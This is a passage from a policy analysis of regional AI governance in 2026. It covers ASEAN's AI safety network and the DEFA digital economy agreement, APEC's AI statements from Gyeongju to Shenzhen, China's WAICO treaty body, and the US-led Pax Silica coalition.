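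ASEAN members have shown that they will share sensitive technical information voluntarily. The ASEAN Regional CERT, a computer emergency response team, passes on warnings about cyberattacks and runs joint exercises. All member states had joined its information-sharing platform by January 2026, according to the ministers' joint statement, and Malaysia coordinates the task force that is setting it up. This is encouraging for the AI Safety Network, but the CERT had an easier start because it could connect existing national teams. Singapore's AI safety institute takes part in the international network of such institutes, but most other ASEAN members have no comparable body.

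Kao calls ASEAN AI SAFE the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network. That may be true, but endorsing a network is easier than building one. For now it is best understood as a plan for a meeting place, to which members might later add shared tests. ASEAN's leadership also has other priorities for AI. In the speech announcing the late-2026 date, Kao said that ASEAN "must move beyond the issue of AI governance principles" and concentrate on putting AI to use. He was opening a centre for the AI industry, so the emphasis is not surprising. But the AI text that ASEAN was preparing for its November 2026 leaders' summit was also about growth, specifically the use of AI by small businesses.

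### What DEFA covers

DEFA came from ASEAN's economic officials rather than its digital ministers. Negotiations began in 2023 and ended at a meeting in Manila from 27 to 29 May 2026 (Abu Hassan, *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*, 2026). The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes it as the first comprehensive digital economy agreement to cover the whole region (*ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, 2026).

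AI is a small part of the digital economy agreement. Much of the agreement is about making trade easier, for example by helping a shop in Penang sell to a customer in Surabaya and get paid. ASEAN (2026), the negotiators' statement at the end of the talks, lists digital trade, cross-border online shopping, data governance and privacy, digital identity, electronic payments, online safety, cybersecurity, competition policy and the movement of skilled workers. AI appears as an example of "emerging technologies".

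The governments hope DEFA will bring large economic gains. Kao put the region's digital economy at 300 billion US dollars in 2025, measured by the total value of goods and services sold. In May he forecast that it would reach 1 trillion dollars by 2030, and said that DEFA could raise the figure to as much as 2 trillion. These forecasts imply growth of about 27 and 46 per cent a year, respectively. The higher figure looks very optimistic, particularly if the agreement takes several years to come into force.

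Kao has described DEFA as legally binding, but a binding treaty can still require very little, depending on the wording of each article. In July Kao said that DEFA would deal with emerging technologies through "cooperation", with a particular focus on AI, and that this would set the stage for regulatory frameworks. An article on cooperation normally obliges governments to hold discussions and exchange information, but not to pass an AI law, ban a use of AI or make companies test their models. If DEFA follows this pattern, a bank in Jakarta will have no new duties under the agreement's AI provisions until Indonesia imposes some.

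### The model in an earlier agreement

Governments had already put AI into a binding trade agreement, though its AI commitments are worded softly. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020, and South Korea joined in 2024. Its module on emerging technologies includes a four-paragraph article on AI. The central commitment is that the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for AI. When they adopt such frameworks, they must also try to consider internationally recognised principles, including transparency, fairness and explainability.

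DEPA shows how much the choice of verb matters.

| Wording | What a government must do | Example in DEPA |
|---|---|---|
| "recognise" | Nothing further | Ethical frameworks for AI have economic and social importance |
| "shall endeavour to" | Make a genuine attempt | Promote the adoption of AI governance frameworks |
| "shall" | Achieve the stated result | Have a legal framework that protects users' personal information |

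If New Zealand complained that Chile had failed to promote AI governance, Chile could probably defend itself by pointing to a published guide or a series of workshops. An arbitrator would have good grounds to find a breach only if Chile had done practically nothing.

DEPA allows formal disputes over its AI article. The agreement provides for mediation and arbitration and exempts only four articles, including those on moving data across borders and on where companies must keep their computers. The AI article is too soft to breach easily, however, and the firmer rules on data cannot go to arbitration. The negotiators apparently would not accept a strong duty and a strong means of enforcing it in the same article.

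DEFA has a much wider membership than DEPA, whose original members were three small, open economies with similar views on digital trade. ASEAN had to find wording acceptable to Singapore, Vietnam and Laos at once, so there is no obvious reason to expect stronger language on AI. But even a weak clause could give officials across Southeast Asia a standing reason to discuss AI rules with each other, and a later government could propose amending it instead of starting a new treaty.

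Even new trade agreements do not routinely cover AI yet. In October 2025, ASEAN and China signed an upgrade to their free trade agreement that added chapters on the digital economy. Kao's summary of those chapters mentions online commerce, data flows, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity, but not AI.

### Source code and the inspection of AI

Source code protection, a less conspicuous part of DEFA, could affect AI regulation more than the agreement's AI provisions do. Abu Hassan reported that Singapore's trade ministry named it among the emerging areas that the agreement addresses. Companies often treat source code, the text that programmers write to make software work, as a trade secret.

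The usual clause stops a government from demanding source code as a condition of letting a foreign company sell its software. One version appears in the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam. The rule has a good commercial purpose, since officials could otherwise pass a company's secrets to a local competitor. But a regulator sometimes has a legitimate reason to inspect a system's code. If a bank in Jakarta buys its credit-scoring software from a company in Singapore, and rural applicants complain of discrimination, Indonesian officials may want to see how the software works.

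How much a source code clause would hinder regulators depends on its exceptions. Several newer trade agreements let a regulator or court require access for a particular investigation but forbid requiring it from every seller. An AI model also consists largely of weights, the numbers it learns during training, and a clause written for ordinary software may leave unclear whether these count as source code. Regulators can learn a good deal without source code or weights by feeding a system test cases and comparing the results. They would therefore have most of what they need if the exception were well drafted, but poor drafting could make DEFA an obstacle to the kind of testing that the AI Safety Network is meant to encourage.

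### Disputes and entry into force

The ASEAN Charter's default procedure for economic disputes allows a panel to rule against a government, but an agreement can replace or exclude that procedure. Negotiators in the region have often done so for digital rules. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 2020 trade agreement between ASEAN's then ten members and five neighbours, including China and Japan, excludes its whole electronic commerce chapter from formal dispute settlement.

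Even if DEFA allows governments to bring disputes over its AI provisions, a case is unlikely. ASEAN adopted an improved dispute procedure in 2004, and its members went at least fifteen years without using it. They prefer to settle disagreements privately. Only governments can bring a case, so a company would have to persuade its own ministry to accuse a neighbour. A ministry seems unlikely to do this over a promise to cooperate on AI. A dispute over blocked data or payments is a more likely first case, because a company can show how much money it has lost.

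After signature, ASEAN economic agreements normally take effect only once governments have completed their domestic procedures, which may include a vote in parliament, and notified the Secretary-General. ASEAN's previous agreement on electronic commerce was signed in January 2019 and took effect nearly three years later, in December 2021. At the same pace, DEFA would take effect around September 2029, though governments may well move faster this time because of the economic gains they expect. Until then, companies cannot rely on the agreement's protections, because signatories have only the general duty in treaty law not to defeat the agreement's purpose.

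### Offers from Australia, Japan and others

Outside governments have been keen to help ASEAN with AI, and each has its own idea of good governance. At the summits in Manila in November 2026, Australia reportedly offered ASEAN a digital cooperation package, and Japan reportedly offered it a partnership on AI safety and security. Either could in principle supply the money and specialists that ASEAN AI SAFE lacks.

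In January 2026 the digital ministers of Japan and ASEAN adopted a joint statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It covers governance, infrastructure, training and the joint development of AI systems. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications commits the two sides to share experience of risk-based rules in areas such as health care, education and finance. It also refers to setting out a "corresponding relationship", apparently between governance frameworks. If so, that would be a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's.

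The joint statement also draws on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code that the G7 issued in 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI. It recommends that they test their systems before release, report on their limits and watch for misuse. No ASEAN country took part in issuing the code, but through Japan it has entered a text that ASEAN's ministers adopted. This is one of the clearer examples of a global safety norm reaching the region, although that text is also voluntary and the norm has so far gone no further.

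Safety is only part of Japan's interest. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development* describes an earlier proposal by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi for Japan and ASEAN to create AI together, partly to avoid domination by the countries that lead the technology. Southeast Asian governments without large AI companies might find the proposal more attractive than advice on risk.

Australia was starting from a weaker position. The digital ministers' January statement describes 2026 work plans with China, Japan, South Korea, India, the United States, Russia and the EU, but none with Australia. Australia has more experience in trade. It signed a digital economy agreement with Singapore in 2020 that includes cooperation on AI, and it already has a free trade agreement with ASEAN. It is also planning its own AI law, so its officials will be working on many of the same questions at home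 that they discuss with ASEAN.

China is trying to become a partner in governance as well as industry. The centre that Kao helped open in Beijing in May will display Chinese and Southeast Asian AI products and train ASEAN officials. Kao suggested there that ASEAN AI SAFE could support a governance framework based on "shared consensus between ASEAN and China". Two days after DEFA was signed, Malaysia, the network's intended host, called for closer cooperation with China on AI governance and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

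ASEAN has long accepted help from everyone, which brings in training and money and keeps any single power from writing the region's rules. But this approach could burden a small safety network. If Japan pays for tests based on the Hiroshima code and China pays for sandboxes based on a different framework, a secretariat with few staff might spend its time reconciling its donors' methods. The network would be better off if ASEAN first chose a small set of its own tests and then asked partners to pay for them. Its working group is the obvious body to choose them.

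### Singapore's plans for 2027

Singapore takes over from the Philippines as ASEAN chair in 2027. The chair runs the leaders' summits and has considerable influence over their agenda, but any decision requires consensus. One of Singapore's agencies already leads ASEAN's working group on AI, an advantage most chairs lack. Singapore will not control all of the year's work, since Brunei will host the digital ministers in January.

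Singapore's stated plans are mainly about the use of AI. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reported in June that the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, wanted to build on the Philippines' efforts to get small businesses to adopt AI. The plans include shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders. The data plan fits well with DEFA, which covers data governance, and Singapore has an interest in other members ratifying the agreement quickly.

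Singapore made its most ambitious AI safety proposal at the United Nations. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, argued that countries need common rules and testing standards for AI and perhaps a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). There is a good case for going to the UN, since most companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese and ASEAN has little power over them. But nearly 200 countries could take many years to agree on testing standards. In the meantime, Singapore could propose a modest version in its own region, such as a shared set of safety questions in Southeast Asian languages. That would give ASEAN AI SAFE a useful first task, provided the network has an office and some staff by then.

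## What APEC members agree on about AI

Officials from both China and the United States have to accept every sentence of an APEC text on AI, whereas neither country has a say over the final wording of ASEAN's texts. Between November 2025 and November 2026, APEC members issued four texts on AI or "emerging technologies", plus a general leaders' text with a passage on the subject. In these texts, they agree that more people and businesses should use AI, that workers need training for it and that governments should tackle its deliberate misuse. They have not agreed on any rules for how companies build or test AI systems.

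### The AI Initiative of 2025

APEC leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative (2026-2030) in Gyeongju, South Korea, at a meeting that ended on 1 November 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues* describes it as APEC's first agreement on AI cooperation. The leaders set three objectives: economic growth through AI innovation, wider participation through training and cooperation, and investment in the energy and infrastructure that AI needs.

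APEC leaders then listed twelve actions, nearly all of them undemanding. Governments can review their own readiness for AI, exchange policy advice, retrain workers and teach the public to use AI responsibly. They can also encourage investors to pay for data centres and power grids. South Korea will fund and run the one new institution, an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and sharing information. The other leaders only "acknowledge" this decision.

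APEC has better arrangements for follow-up than ASEAN has for its guides. Two APEC working groups, one on the digital economy and one on telecommunications, review progress together every year, with a final review in 2030. The digital economy group reports the results to senior officials. But the leaders set no targets, so the reviewers have nothing to measure a member against. If one government trained 10,000 civil servants to use AI and another trained none, the reviewers could record the difference but could not call the second government's record a failure, because the leaders only encouraged "efforts" to train people.

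The Initiative uses the words "secure", "reliable" and "challenges", but not "safe" or "risk". It refers only to "appropriate specialized international organizations", without naming the UN, the OECD or the global AI summits. American preferences may partly explain these choices. GDN Online reported that analysts saw Washington's views in the main Gyeongju declaration, which, unlike the previous year's, did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization. China was already looking beyond APEC for something more ambitious, and President Xi Jinping used his closing remarks in Gyeongju to propose the organisation that became WAICO.

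### The Chengdu Statement

APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026. Their Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026) uses the word "encourage" 18 times in 18 paragraphs. The ministers mostly encourage "member economies", meaning their own governments. Their firmest promise is to continue their existing cooperation on the flow of data and on trust in digital transactions.

Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, spoke of the need to "build consensus on approaches to AI", according to APEC's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI's Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026). In paragraph 3 of the statement, the ministers instead acknowledge members' "different approaches" to digital and AI policy. The leaders had used almost the same phrase in Gyeongju. Officials who need consensus often reuse old wording because everyone has already accepted it. A government could also cite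 the phrase to defend its own rules, for example if American officials complained that China's controls on AI-generated content were too strict, or Chinese officials complained that American rules were too lax.

Some passages look like compromises. The ministers support sharing AI knowledge and technologies, but only voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms", so no company has to hand over a model or a trade secret. They encourage support for open-source models, which China promotes, but with respect for intellectual property and "strong security assurance", two points American officials often raise.

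The ministers write most forcefully about fraud. They express "deep concern" about the growth of online scams across the region and "call on" members, a stronger verb than "encourage", to promote innovation that addresses such risks. They also name data breaches and the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies as risks. Scams are a good subject for consensus because no government wants to defend them and they hurt people in every member economy.

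### What the ministers agreed about standards

Chinese officials and state media have described the Chengdu meetings as the start of broader cooperation. *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried by China Economic Net, calls the ministers' text an "action framework" for the coming years. Wei Wei, an official from China's industry ministry, said that China would work with APEC economies to improve coordination on standards, risk monitoring and emergency response, according to the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website. China also announced a centre in Qianhai, Shenzhen, for cooperation on cross-border data flows, including regulatory alignment. APEC's own press account has a similarly hopeful tone and lists interoperability and "greater collaboration on standards" among the actions under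 consideration.

The Chengdu Statement mentions technical standards only once, in paragraph 13, where ministers encourage the voluntary sharing of best practices on seven subjects. Technical standards are fifth on the list, which also includes data protection, supply chains and the safety of children online. Interoperability appears only where the ministers "note" existing APEC projects.

The difference would matter to a firm in Shenzhen that has had its medical chatbot tested in China and wants to sell it in Chile. With mutual recognition, Chile's regulator would accept the Chinese certificate. With aligned standards but no mutual recognition, the regulator might repeat the test, but the firm would at least face the same questions both times. Under the Chengdu Statement, Chinese officials can explain their test to Chilean officials if both sides want to, but the firm still has to meet whatever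 requirements Chile sets. China can fairly present the meeting as an opening for work on common standards, but not as an agreement by the other twenty members to do that work. The Qianhai centre is a Chinese plan that the ministers did not mention.

A day after the ministers met, China hosted a High-Level Forum on AI in the same city. The forum produced APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which covers secure development, responsible adoption, an environment that favours innovation, and broad cooperation. *AI Cooperation Priorities Outlined for Asia-Pacific* (Chen and Cui, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, calls it a "roadmap", but the statement has no dates or stages and does not mention standards. Its most specific commitment is to hold policy dialogues on AI during the plenary meetings of the digital economy group.

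Participants at the forum called for more transparency from AI developers and for "interoperable governance approaches", according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026). Neither request is in the agreed statement. Any speaker can propose transparency, but the governments of the countries where most of the developers are based have to accept what the statement says.

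### How "AI" nearly disappeared from the leaders' texts

China wanted the leaders to adopt a text on AI at their November meeting in Shenzhen. In August, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told senior officials that outcome documents on AI and the digital economy would build on the July meetings (Ma, 2026, *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu at the Opening Session*). China had a proposal ready by mid-November. It would have encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy while calling for safe and trusted development, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026).

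On 17 November, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, told reporters that members had reached an important consensus on AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). He mentioned safe deployment, responsible use and the role of data, but did not say what members had agreed. The day before, the United States had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from accessing advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries.

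The leaders met on 18 and 19 November and adopted two texts that relate to AI. In the main one, the Shenzhen Outlook, APEC (2026) reaffirms its "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles". Its passage on innovation supports "responsible approaches" to technology, more digital infrastructure and the flow of data across borders. The passage uses the term "AI" only in the name of the 2025 Initiative, which the leaders commend, and otherwise refers to "digital and emerging technologies".

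APEC (2026) issued a separate leaders' statement on using these technologies for employment and prosperity, which covers training, small businesses, working conditions and job creation. Again "AI" occurs only in the Initiative's name, while "digital and emerging technologies" occurs 14 times in six paragraphs. The longer phrase was probably a late substitution, judging by how awkward some of the sentences are, and a comparison with earlier APEC texts supports this.

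| Wording that members had already accepted | Wording in the Shenzhen texts |
|---|---|
| "foundational AI knowledge" (AI Initiative) | "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" (employment statement) |
| "navigate the AI transition" (AI Initiative) | "navigating the digital and emerging technologies transition" (employment statement) |
| "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" (Chengdu Statement) | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies" (Shenzhen Outlook) |

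The Chinese version of the Outlook, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), still refers to the misuse of artificial intelligence in the sentence on risks, probably because the translation kept a phrase that negotiators had removed from the English. The governments don't seem to have said who wanted the change or why, so there isn't enough evidence to blame either power. But the members had accepted the plain term "AI" in July, and at least one of them was apparently no longer willing to accept it by November.

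The employment statement also leaves out China's call for safe and trusted development and mentions only workplace safety. The overlap in subjects suggests that the statement grew out of the Chinese proposal. If so, the negotiators kept the uses of AI in hospitals, schools and energy but dropped the safeguards. The Outlook encourages governments to address data breaches, scams and misuse, but it adds nothing to the list that ministers had agreed in Chengdu.

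The leaders were a little firmer on standards than their ministers. They promised to "strengthen cooperation on standards and conformity assessment procedures", which are the checks that show whether a product meets a standard. The promise is in a paragraph about transport, customs and trade, and covers goods in general. Officials who want to work on AI standards could cite it, but it does not require any such work.

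The title is weak evidence of a defeat. Ma had promised a "Shenzhen Declaration" and the leaders adopted an "Outlook", but APEC (2026) lists the text on its website as the "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration". The text would be non-binding under either name.

### Advanced models

The AI Initiative, the two Chengdu texts, the employment statement and the technology passages of the Outlook do not cover the risks of advanced models, which brought governments to Bletchley in 2023. None mentions AI that could evade human control, improve itself or help someone build a biological weapon. None includes a request for developers to test a model before releasing it.

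The phrase "deliberate misuse of AI" comes closest to covering catastrophic risks. It could in principle include a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, but the ministers put it beside data breaches and online scams, which suggests they had ordinary crime in mind. It doesn't cover loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm that nobody intended.

APEC's economic purpose explains much of this omission. Its members send ministers for trade and telecommunications rather than for security. Participants in the Chengdu forum said that the next challenge for AI was to put the technology to use rather than to develop more powerful models. That priority is reasonable for a government with few AI developers of its own, but odd for a region that includes the two leading countries in AI, where companies are still building more powerful models as fast as they can.

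The large powers can discuss catastrophic risks in smaller meetings. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin held a separate meeting in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. *Shenzhen APEC* (Singh, 2026) lists the declaration's four subjects, and AI is not among them.

### Lowest common denominator or rare agreement?

These texts can be read as the minimum that 21 governments would agree to. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, found "more pomp and circumstance than substance" in the leaders' meeting and expected the technology rivalry between the United States and China to continue. The AI texts fit that judgement. A government can comply with the Initiative, the Chengdu texts and the employment statement without changing what it already does, and none of them mentions chips or export controls, the main practical dispute between the two countries over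 AI.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, took the opposite view and called the Outlook "ambitious, practical and comprehensive", according to People's Daily Online's *APEC Shenzhen meeting new peak in Asia-Pacific economic cooperation* (2026). As the host, China had reason to praise it. Singh argues more persuasively that it was creditable for all 21 members to take part and adopt a text, even without a breakthrough. APEC's texts are among the very few documents on AI that both Washington and Beijing have agreed to. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but has no seat at the UN, has agreed to them too.

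The United States and China rarely agree on AI, but they have also done so outside APEC, when both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. APEC can add continuity because, unlike the summit series, it has standing working groups, a yearly review until 2030 and a promise of regular dialogues on AI. These are useful if repeated contact leads to more specific agreements, but the first year's evidence of that is mixed. The ministers in Chengdu named the misuse of AI as a risk, which the leaders in Gyeongju had not done, but four months later the leaders in Shenzhen hardly used the term "AI".

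The texts contain only what every member could accept, and their value depends on how officials use the meetings they provide for. Fraud is the obvious place to begin, because members already use their strongest language on it. When Vietnam hosts APEC in 2027, American and Chinese officials could use one of the AI dialogues to compare how they test whether a chatbot will help a scammer. They would not need to negotiate a new mandate, since paragraph 13 of the Chengdu Statement already lists technical standards and anti-scam measures together.

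## The World AI Cooperation Organization and US-led coalitions

APEC's texts on AI need the consent of both China and the United States. Outside APEC, each power has formed its own group of countries. China's is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty-based body in Shanghai that focuses on training and access to AI. The American group, Pax Silica, is a looser coalition concerned with the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. Nine of ASEAN's eleven members have joined one or the other, and Kazakhstan has joined both.

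### From an initiative to a treaty

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China called for governments to test AI systems and grade them by risk, and for developing countries to have an equal voice in setting rules. It also objected to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, an objection aimed at American limits on chip sales. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles, that national sovereignty should be respected and that countries should develop AI as a global public good under the UN.

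Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the same day China published a 13-point action plan on global AI governance. The plan favours a shared system for testing AI risks and the exchange of information about threats. It also supports technical standards work through the established global bodies, ISO, IEC and ITU, which makes it harder to portray China as simply building a rival system. But the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said at the time that the new organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

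Chinese officials spent the next year recruiting members. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that by June 2026 they were presenting the organisation as a response to developing countries' calls to narrow the digital divide. Governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

### What the agreement sets up

According to SESEC's summary of the agreement, WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state may join. SESEC compares WAICO with the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-linked body, but says WAICO's main constituency is developing countries.

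WAICO has three work priorities:

- Capacity building, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges on policy.
- Matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and building open-source projects together.
- Supporting the UN's role, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

Neither SESEC nor China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) explains how the Council votes, who funds the organisation or how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. Laos could block a technical guideline that China wants if the Council decides by consensus, but not if it votes by majority. A government that disliked the result of a majority vote might still ignore it. Whatever the voting rule, a Secretariat that depends on its host for most of its money would find it hard to work against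 the host's wishes.

Safety is among WAICO's general aims, since the agreement calls for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But none of its three priorities is about testing advanced models or preventing people from losing control of them. According to Caixin Global, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was in Shanghai for the signing, called for governance standards that countries would mutually recognise, covering model testing, risk identification and liability. A WAICO working group could take up this proposal, but so far it is not part of the organisation's programme.

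The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. The RCC does not specify whether harmonising means helping members adopt ISO texts, writing new standards or spreading Chinese ones.

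### Signatures and ratification

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement at the ceremony. Laos sent a deputy prime minister and Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Eight more countries, including Brunei and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Vietnam signed at a lower level, through the acting head of its embassy in Beijing.

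There were 37 signatories by early August. Seven belong to ASEAN: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste were not on the list, though Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke in Shanghai. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's land and population. On current figures, their share of the population is closer to 40 per cent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

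By 9 November, China counted 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Xinhua report by 曹 and 孙 (2026). The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not name the newest member.

A signature only signals an intention to join, as with the Council of Europe's convention. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Guo said that China was the first to do so, nearly four months after the signing ceremony, and described the organisation as still being set up. Most of the 38 founding members have therefore only signed, and some may take years to ratify, as with DEFA.

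Signing a treaty is a bigger step than endorsing a declaration, yet seven ASEAN governments signed the WAICO treaty and only five are listed as endorsing the New Delhi summit's voluntary text. Brunei, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam signed the treaty but are not on the New Delhi list. Their absence may only mean that they did not submit the paperwork, but it suggests that the summit series has less influence in Southeast Asia than its organisers might like.

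### Why governments join

One view is that WAICO will spread Chinese standards. Most members have limited technical capacity, as SESEC points out, so their officials would struggle to challenge a detailed draft written by Chinese experts. SESEC likens the organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will have a real say or adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

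The other view is that members mainly want training and access to technology. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* said China had "been making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity building. In Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia. In November, Guo also spoke of practical cooperation and training for developing countries, but did not mention the guidelines Ma had promised in 2025.

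China's offer is real but fairly small. According to Caixin Global, Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres for ASEAN and other regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If all the training places went to WAICO's 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a visible difference to a ministry in Laos, but hardly to one in a country as large as Indonesia.

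Access to China's open models is a weak reason to join because anyone can download them. Thailand can use them as easily as Cambodia can. Membership would have to bring something that is not already available to everyone, such as computing power or engineers to adapt a model to Khmer. Computing power would be difficult for China to give away because American export controls limit its own supply of advanced chips.

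Leaders' speeches are poor evidence of motive, because no prime minister would announce joining in order to copy another country's rules. Both views could also be right. A Cambodian official could attend a course in Shanghai only for the skills, learn a Chinese method for testing chatbots, and later write that method into a government tender because it is the one the staff know. WAICO's matching service could have the same effect if Chinese suppliers brought their standards with their products.

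Procurement records would be a better guide to whether WAICO spreads Chinese standards. To use invented numbers, researchers might find that in 2026, 5 of 50 government tenders for AI systems refer to a Chinese standard in both Cambodia, which joined WAICO, and Thailand, which did not. If the count rises by 2030 to 20 in Cambodia and 19 in Thailand, Chinese standards have spread, but WAICO is unlikely to be the reason, and sales by Chinese companies would be a better explanation. If the count rises to 20 in Cambodia but stays at 5 in Thailand, WAICO becomes a much more plausible cause, although Cambodia was already closer to China and might have adopted more Chinese standards anyway.

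WAICO's first technical document will provide some evidence sooner. A document that mostly refers members to ISO and IEC texts would fit China's 2025 action plan, while one that reproduces Chinese national standards would support the critics. It would also support them if a member lost its training places after adopting rules closer to Europe's. For now, there is better evidence that members joined to get training than that they want Chinese rules, but they could still adopt Chinese standards later.

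### Pax Silica and the San Francisco declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica, named after the raw material for silicon chips, in Washington on 11 December 2025. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the original members as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. India was not among them, as NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted, but it had joined by June 2026. The Philippines and Kazakhstan were also members by then, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

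Pax Silica has 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. A wider group of 35 economies signed a statement on AI opportunity at the coalition's June summit. Bean reports criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on American interests.

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Seven of the ten are in Asia if one counts the Middle East, but Singapore is the only ASEAN member.

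The signatories accept a shared responsibility to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue influence". They plan five working groups and have imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) mentions a proposed US$250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but questions how the governments will finance and monitor them.

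"Security" in this declaration concerns who can buy advanced chips and whether a hostile state could cut off a mineral. It has little to do with AI safety as officials at Bletchley used the term, since a country could fully secure its supply chains and still have no way to test a model.

The coalition's members do not agree on AI safety rules either. President Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Australia wants a law requiring companies to allow independent evaluations of their models, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promoted Australian safety standards to ASEAN leaders just as his government was signing the American declaration, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US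 and China* (2026). South Korea already has a binding AI law. Governments that join Pax Silica are choosing suppliers and industrial policy partners, and they remain free to adopt different AI rules.

China replied through Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), which accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and of politicising the supply chain. The complaint repeats the language of the 2023 initiative. It is partly justified, since one purpose of the coalition is to rely less on China. But the coalition has grown from nine countries to 24 in under a year, which weakens the claim that it is small.

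### Members of both groups and of neither

The table shows where ASEAN's eleven members and four other Asian countries stand, using The National's June list for Pax Silica. Bean counts slightly more members than that list includes, so the table may be missing one or two recent members.

| Country | Signed the WAICO agreement by August 2026 | In Pax Silica by June 2026 | Signed the San Francisco declaration |
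|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | Yes | No | No |
| India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | No | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thailand, Timor-Leste | No | No | No |

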